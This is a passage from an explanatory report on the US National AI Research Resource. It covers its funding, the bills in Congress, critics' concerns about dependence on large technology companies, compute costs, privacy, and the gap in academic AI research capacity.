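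The jobs are not quite the same. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), ruled out using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, do research, or hold competitions for choosing resources. But the task force had also budgeted for computers separately, so hardware can't explain the gap. A better explanation is that other, separately funded teams still do much of the pilot's daily work, and the center looks after a few hundred projects rather than tens of thousands of users. If NAIRR grew to the size the task force intended, $7 million a year would almost certainly be too little.

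### The public money

NSF's budget documents show a small program. (The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.)

| Fiscal year | Money for NAIRR |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Congress encouraged NSF to support the pilot but named no sum |
| 2025 | NSF requested $30 million; Congress repeated the agency's overall 2024 funding level |
| 2026 | Congress provided $30 million for the pilot |
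| 2027 | NSF asked to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, within a smaller AI budget |

The clearest figure is for 2026. The House committee proposed $25 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Congress raised that to $30 million in the final deal it passed in January 2026, Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports. This is about 7 percent of the $440 million a year the task force wanted, and 3 percent of the low end of Li's original range.

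The $30 million doesn't cover all of NAIRR's costs. The Department of Energy pays for the supercomputer time it lends from its own budget, and NSF pays for its own research computers under other budget headings. In its 2025 request, for example, NSF asked to raise spending on advanced computing systems and services from $99.5 million to $175 million, though only part of that would have served NAIRR. Even so, the federal government hasn't made anything like the dedicated equipment purchases that the task force planned.

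The larger threat to the program has come from proposed cuts to NSF itself. The Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion for the agency in fiscal 2026, a 56.9 percent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, 3.4 percent less than the year before.

The administration again sought to cut NSF's budget for 2027. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes reducing the agency's regular funding to $3.96 billion. Spending on AI would drop from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, and the budget of the computing directorate, which houses NAIRR, would fall by 63 percent. In May, the House Appropriations Committee again proposed a much smaller cut to NSF's funding, to $7.0 billion, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association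 of social scientists.

AI does better than most subjects in the request, and NAIRR could survive such a budget. But many of its users might not, and free computer time is of little use to a laboratory that can't pay anyone to use it. NSF estimated that it would make 2,100 research grants in 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025, and support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200.

### The bills in Congress

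The operations center gives NAIRR an organization, but Congress still has not passed a law establishing the resource. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote and approved the CREATE AI Act during the 2023–2024 Congress, but the bill died when that Congress ended. When NSF invited bids for the center in September 2025, FedScoop reported in *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* that Congress had yet to authorize a full-scale NAIRR, despite support from both parties.

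Members of Congress made three more proposals for the National AI Research Resource in 2025 and 2026. One is H.R. 2385, a new House version of the CREATE AI Act from March 2025. It again cites the task force's report and would set up a steering subcommittee (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Heinrich and three other senators reintroduced their own version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026. It would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, using resources contributed by federal agencies, states and organizations outside government. According to Congress Docket's summary, a program management office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would oversee operations, prepare the budget and delegate tasks through competitions. NSF had already assigned such an office to supervise the operations center. The bill would therefore make much of what exists permanent and keep the pilot's model of pooled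 contributions.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of a much broader AI law, *The Great American AI Act*. It gives NAIRR one section, in a part on research and development that also covers public data and the liquid cooling of computers. Being in a larger package could help NAIRR, since the original task force became law that way, but it also means that opposition to other parts of the draft could hold NAIRR back. NSF did not mention any new authorizing law when it announced the operations center that September.

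Authorization would make the program harder for a future administration to close, but it would not guarantee much money. Congress authorized $17.8 billion for NSF as a whole in fiscal 2026 and then appropriated less than half of that.

HAI continued to support legislation after the task force finished, and hosted Eshoo's speech on public-sector AI research in 2023. It has no visible part in running the pilot. None of the 28 outside pledges comes from HAI, and NSF's page about NAIRR lists Li only as a former member of the task force.

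## Would a national resource weaken the large technology companies' hold on AI research?

HAI promoted a national resource partly as a counterweight to a few rich companies. Some critics expected it to make those companies stronger, and others thought the companies could do the job better than the government. Even its supporters had reason to worry that it would be too small to matter.

### Public money for cloud companies

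On 1 October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study technology's effects on society, asked the task force to recommend against building shared infrastructure. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, along with the software researchers use, so the government would have to license NAIRR from the companies whose power it hoped to balance. They said this would make universities even more reliant on those companies and make the companies harder for regulators to restrain. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

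The two groups had some reason to be suspicious. NSCAI's members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and several companies that backed the 2020 bill could expect to sell to the new resource. Etchemendy had told *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake", because it would be obsolete within a few years. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also favored commercial clouds. "We have to hitch ourselves to that wagon," he said, according to RTInsights' *Tech Giants Back National Research Cloud*.

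HAI's blueprint came out later that month and recommended public machines for the long run, so its team had already moved away from Etchemendy's position. The four lead writers then answered their critics in The Hill with *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They wrote of the concentration of power in private companies, "We're already there." New AI PhDs had been equally likely to choose universities or companies a decade earlier, but were now twice as likely to choose companies, which could direct or veto their research. The HAI team argued that the imbalance would only grow without a national cloud.

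Google and IBM responded by proposing that NAIRR use several cloud providers. Andrew Moore, the Google executive on the task force, said in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that none of the large companies thought academia should depend on a single supplier. Using several providers would stop one company from monopolizing NAIRR, but the critics were objecting to the large companies as a group.

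The objection is weak if it is about how much money the cloud companies would gain. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) estimate that the global cloud market is worth $600 billion and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold over two-thirds of it. The task force wanted to spend $375 million a year on computing, data and other resources. If the cloud companies received all of it, their market would grow by less than a tenth of a percent.

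Dependence on the companies is a more serious worry. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that the companies' offers to the pilot often came with "strings attached", and the donors' lists of approved topics support this. The task force's design let universities and federal laboratories compete to supply the full NAIRR, so she went too far in describing it as essentially a set of licensing contracts for cloud companies.

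The pilot's early supply of compute partly supports both sides. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, counted six public systems in the pilot in 2024, one of which, Summit, provided 87.5 percent of their combined capacity. The government could clearly supply large amounts of compute without renting it. But Summit was due to retire that October, and researchers could use only part of each machine's time.

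By a rough calculation, the companies' gifts were large compared with the public supply of computing time. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving eight of Nvidia's A100 chips from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. At that rate, the public computing time that CSET could measure would have cost about $5 million, and Microsoft alone pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Even at twice the price, Microsoft's pledge would buy more than the public machines initially supplied, although its credits had to last for the whole pilot.

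Public ownership doesn't end the dependence either, because the government still has to buy the chips. Taufer and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 80 percent.

The critics' argument applies best to the version of NAIRR now in Congress. MeriTalk reported that under the House's 2025 CREATE AI Act, NAIRR would run on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new federal money. The House science committee has approved the bill, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, endorses it, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The companies would get less taxpayer money under this arrangement but have more say over what researchers could do.

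AI Now and Data & Society wanted to spend the money on scholarships, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and NSF research institutes without corporate co-funding. These would support independent criticism of the industry but do little for a researcher who needs to run experiments on a large model.

### Cloud credits without a public system

The HAI team also answered "free marketeers", who it said wanted to rely entirely on companies to give researchers cloud credits. Few organizations that advised the task force went that far. Cary, a CSET researcher, recommended providing compute through NSF's existing CloudBank program, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wanted a mixture of public clouds, private clouds and machines on researchers' own premises. The Center for Data Innovation's *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021) proposed a nonprofit, modeled on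 the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, that would pass federal money to universities' own computing centers as well as to a national cloud.

The Washington Examiner commentary *The government has no business in AI* makes the harder free-market case against government data centers in general. It argues that legislators would fight over where to put a public data center and that later administrations could insist on union labor or American-made equipment, so it would cost more and take longer to build than a private one.

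HAI's main reply, in both The Hill and the blueprint, was that owning hardware is cheaper than renting it. Khandelwal and colleagues later found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own and $650,000 to rent. If their ownership figure covers only the hardware, adding the task force's 20 percent a year for running costs would double it, and renting would then cost about 1.6 times as much as owning. Renting still makes sense for a laboratory that needs 100 GPUs for one week a year.

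The team also pointed to Landsat. The government charged about $600 for each satellite image until 2008, and research flourished once the images were free. This is a better argument for open data than for public computers, because any number of people can copy a satellite image, while an hour on a GPU goes to one user.

Cost has also worried some of the bill's potential supporters. Semafor reported in late 2024 that some conservative lawmakers had concerns about paying for academics' compute. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, saw value in the plan in its *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, but warned that the overlapping committees could slow purchases and thought researchers might avoid a service that depended on several agencies' unpredictable budgets. The administration's proposed cuts to NSF make that fear reasonable. However, federally funded credits would be exposed to the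 same cuts and would leave nothing behind when the money ran out, while a machine the government had already bought could keep running for a few years.

### Privacy and vulnerable groups

AI Now and Data & Society wanted the government to pause NAIRR until it had solved the privacy problems of opening government data. They warned that even anonymized records could put people at risk, and that privacy techniques worked much better in theory than in practice. They also feared that NAIRR would encourage more of the large-scale AI that had already discriminated against marginalized groups, and add to computing's carbon emissions.

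The HAI team replied that a national cloud would let more people, including social scientists and humanities scholars, examine and audit AI systems. At least one pilot project, the Louisiana study of how attackers could manipulate coding assistants, fits that description. But some of the work the critics had in mind, such as legal and historical research on surveillance, needs salaries and access to documents more than it needs GPUs.

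The article in The Hill promised only to open data "in a privacy-preserving fashion". The blueprint had more detailed safeguards, and the task force added civil-rights criteria for reviewing research, as described in Nextgov's *Plan for Federal AI Research and Development Resource Emphasizes Diversity in Innovation* (2023). Nobody has tested these protections at scale, because the pilot has not opened the most sensitive records.

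The technical problem remains in 2026. One promising approach is federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without moving their patients' records. Each trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, recommends this approach for NAIRR, but founded a company in the field and so has an interest in promoting it. Klosowski also notes that attackers can sometimes recover details of the training data from those changes or from the finished model.

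This is a good reason to keep medical records out of NAIRR for now, but not to pause all of it, since analyzing satellite images or testing a coding assistant exposes no patients. The critics' point about later use is harder to answer. NAIRR can screen a project before granting access, but once the researchers publish their model, a company can use it in ways no reviewer approved. The HAI team did not address this in The Hill.

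### How large is the gap?

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a turn. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer. Khandelwal's team recruited this small sample through social media and word of mouth, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

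Companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2024 the share was nearly 90 percent, and the research group Epoch AI found no notable models from academia, as Allen and Taufer point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). These figures show only who builds prominent models, which is a narrower question than who does important research.

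The task force's full plan would have cost about $440 million a year. Private investment in American AI was roughly 650 times as much, at $285.9 billion, according to the latest AI Index figure reported by Quartz. That investment also pays for salaries and offices and doesn't measure companies' spending on compute, so chip purchases give a more direct comparison. CSET reported that in 2024 Meta planned to acquire more than 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for a small machine, those would cost $10.5 billion, or 24 years of NAIRR's planned budget. Meta may well have paid less per chip.

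The pilot is smaller still. CSET estimated that the pilot's six public systems would have matched about 5,000 H100s if researchers could have used them all full time. Switzerland was preparing to give its universities 10,000. Britain has committed up to £2 billion through 2030 to its own public AI resource, according to Fortune (2026), so other governments evidently think spending on this scale is worthwhile.

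### Research below the frontier

NAIRR will not let universities compete to train the largest models. CSET calculated that the pilot's entire initial allocation of public compute was enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to develop, so even the task force's $375 million a year would have paid for only about three such projects, with almost nothing left for anyone else. The gap is also widening, because the computing power used to train notable models grows about 3.3 times a year, according to the AI Index. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold in the two years between NAIRR's planned equipment purchases.

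Taufer and colleagues, who supported a national resource, wrote for the Computing Research Association that the government "cannot, and should not, attempt to compete with private industry". They wanted it to pay for research that companies neglect, such as explaining why models make particular decisions and learning from small amounts of data.

Much of that work needs far less compute. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarizes an NSF workshop where researchers described academic AI as mostly student projects with small or medium needs, and a smaller number of very demanding ones. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80 percent of respondents used GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17 percent trained even fairly small general-purpose models from scratch.

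More of them could do so with modest help. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on different machines and calculated the total. Four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 with better use of memory and faster software. A model seven times as large would still take the same four chips 170 days, so an allocation of a few dozen GPUs would make a real difference to a project like this.

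Small experiments can also correct mistaken beliefs about large models. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, to its method of matching pictures to captions. Three years later, more controlled experiments showed that the method mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that academics could have discovered this sooner if more of them had been able to run such tests.

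NAIRR can easily support teaching and most applied science. A biologist adapting an existing model to classify cells, for example, doesn't need a frontier company's budget. NAIRR can also support much of interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, if researchers share machines, as the National Deep Inference Fabric is designed to let them do.

A national resource would do little to weaken companies' control over research on commercial models whose parameters are secret. The main obstacle to interpretability research on these models is getting the developer's permission, which NAIRR can't provide. Outside evaluators need less access because they can learn a lot from a model's answers, but the company still decides who may query the model and on what terms. The AI Index describes the most capable models as the least transparent.

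### What academics lack besides compute

*Resource Democratization*, based on a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and companies. A CSET survey found that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, although heavy users of compute worried about it more. That weakens HAI's argument in The Hill that a national cloud would help slow the drift of PhDs into companies. A national cloud might still help the minority whose research depends on large machines.

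More GPUs may not produce better papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) and found that those with more compute tended to receive more citations. But well-equipped laboratories usually also have more money, more staff and more famous researchers. On their project's website, *Chasing Compute*, the researchers caution that adding GPUs does not inherently increase a paper's impact. They still recommend shared computing so that poorer institutions can take part.

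In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued to the task force that a place with few AI researchers may need research funding before it can use a supercomputer. Utah and South Dakota both had little access to powerful computers, but Utah had an internationally known computing institute, while the think tank could find no high-level research facility in South Dakota.

Shared machines also take time to learn. Participants in the NSF workshop said that many researchers preferred their own small clusters, which were available before conference deadlines, even though graduate students had to spend time repairing them. National systems made users wait in a queue and required proposals that were hard to write for exploratory work. These obstacles favor universities with experienced staff. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities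 made up about 71 percent of users of NSF's national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, before the pilot began.

Researchers who win an award may still be unable to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to advanced AI or compute, including the NAIRR pilot and HAI's own Google Cloud credit scheme. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or what they achieved. The pilot and HAI's scheme were in both groups. In eight or nine, the terms did not clearly show that a researcher could start work without further approval from their university.

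Lavinda described one such case. A program had awarded Lavinda's team an AI workspace with 25 seats, but university policy required approval even for free tools. The request for approval produced an automated ticket and no substantive reply in the next 18 days.

One slow reply can't show how common the problem is, and the case did not involve NAIRR. The count of programs without a clear path is also uncertain, because Lavinda used AI to classify the terms twice and the two results often differed on that question. The study relied on an NSF web page for the pilot, so fuller rules elsewhere might fill some of the gaps. But the practical suggestion is sound, and NAIRR's new operations center could record how many awards researchers use and how long they take to start, which NSF's published project counts don't include.
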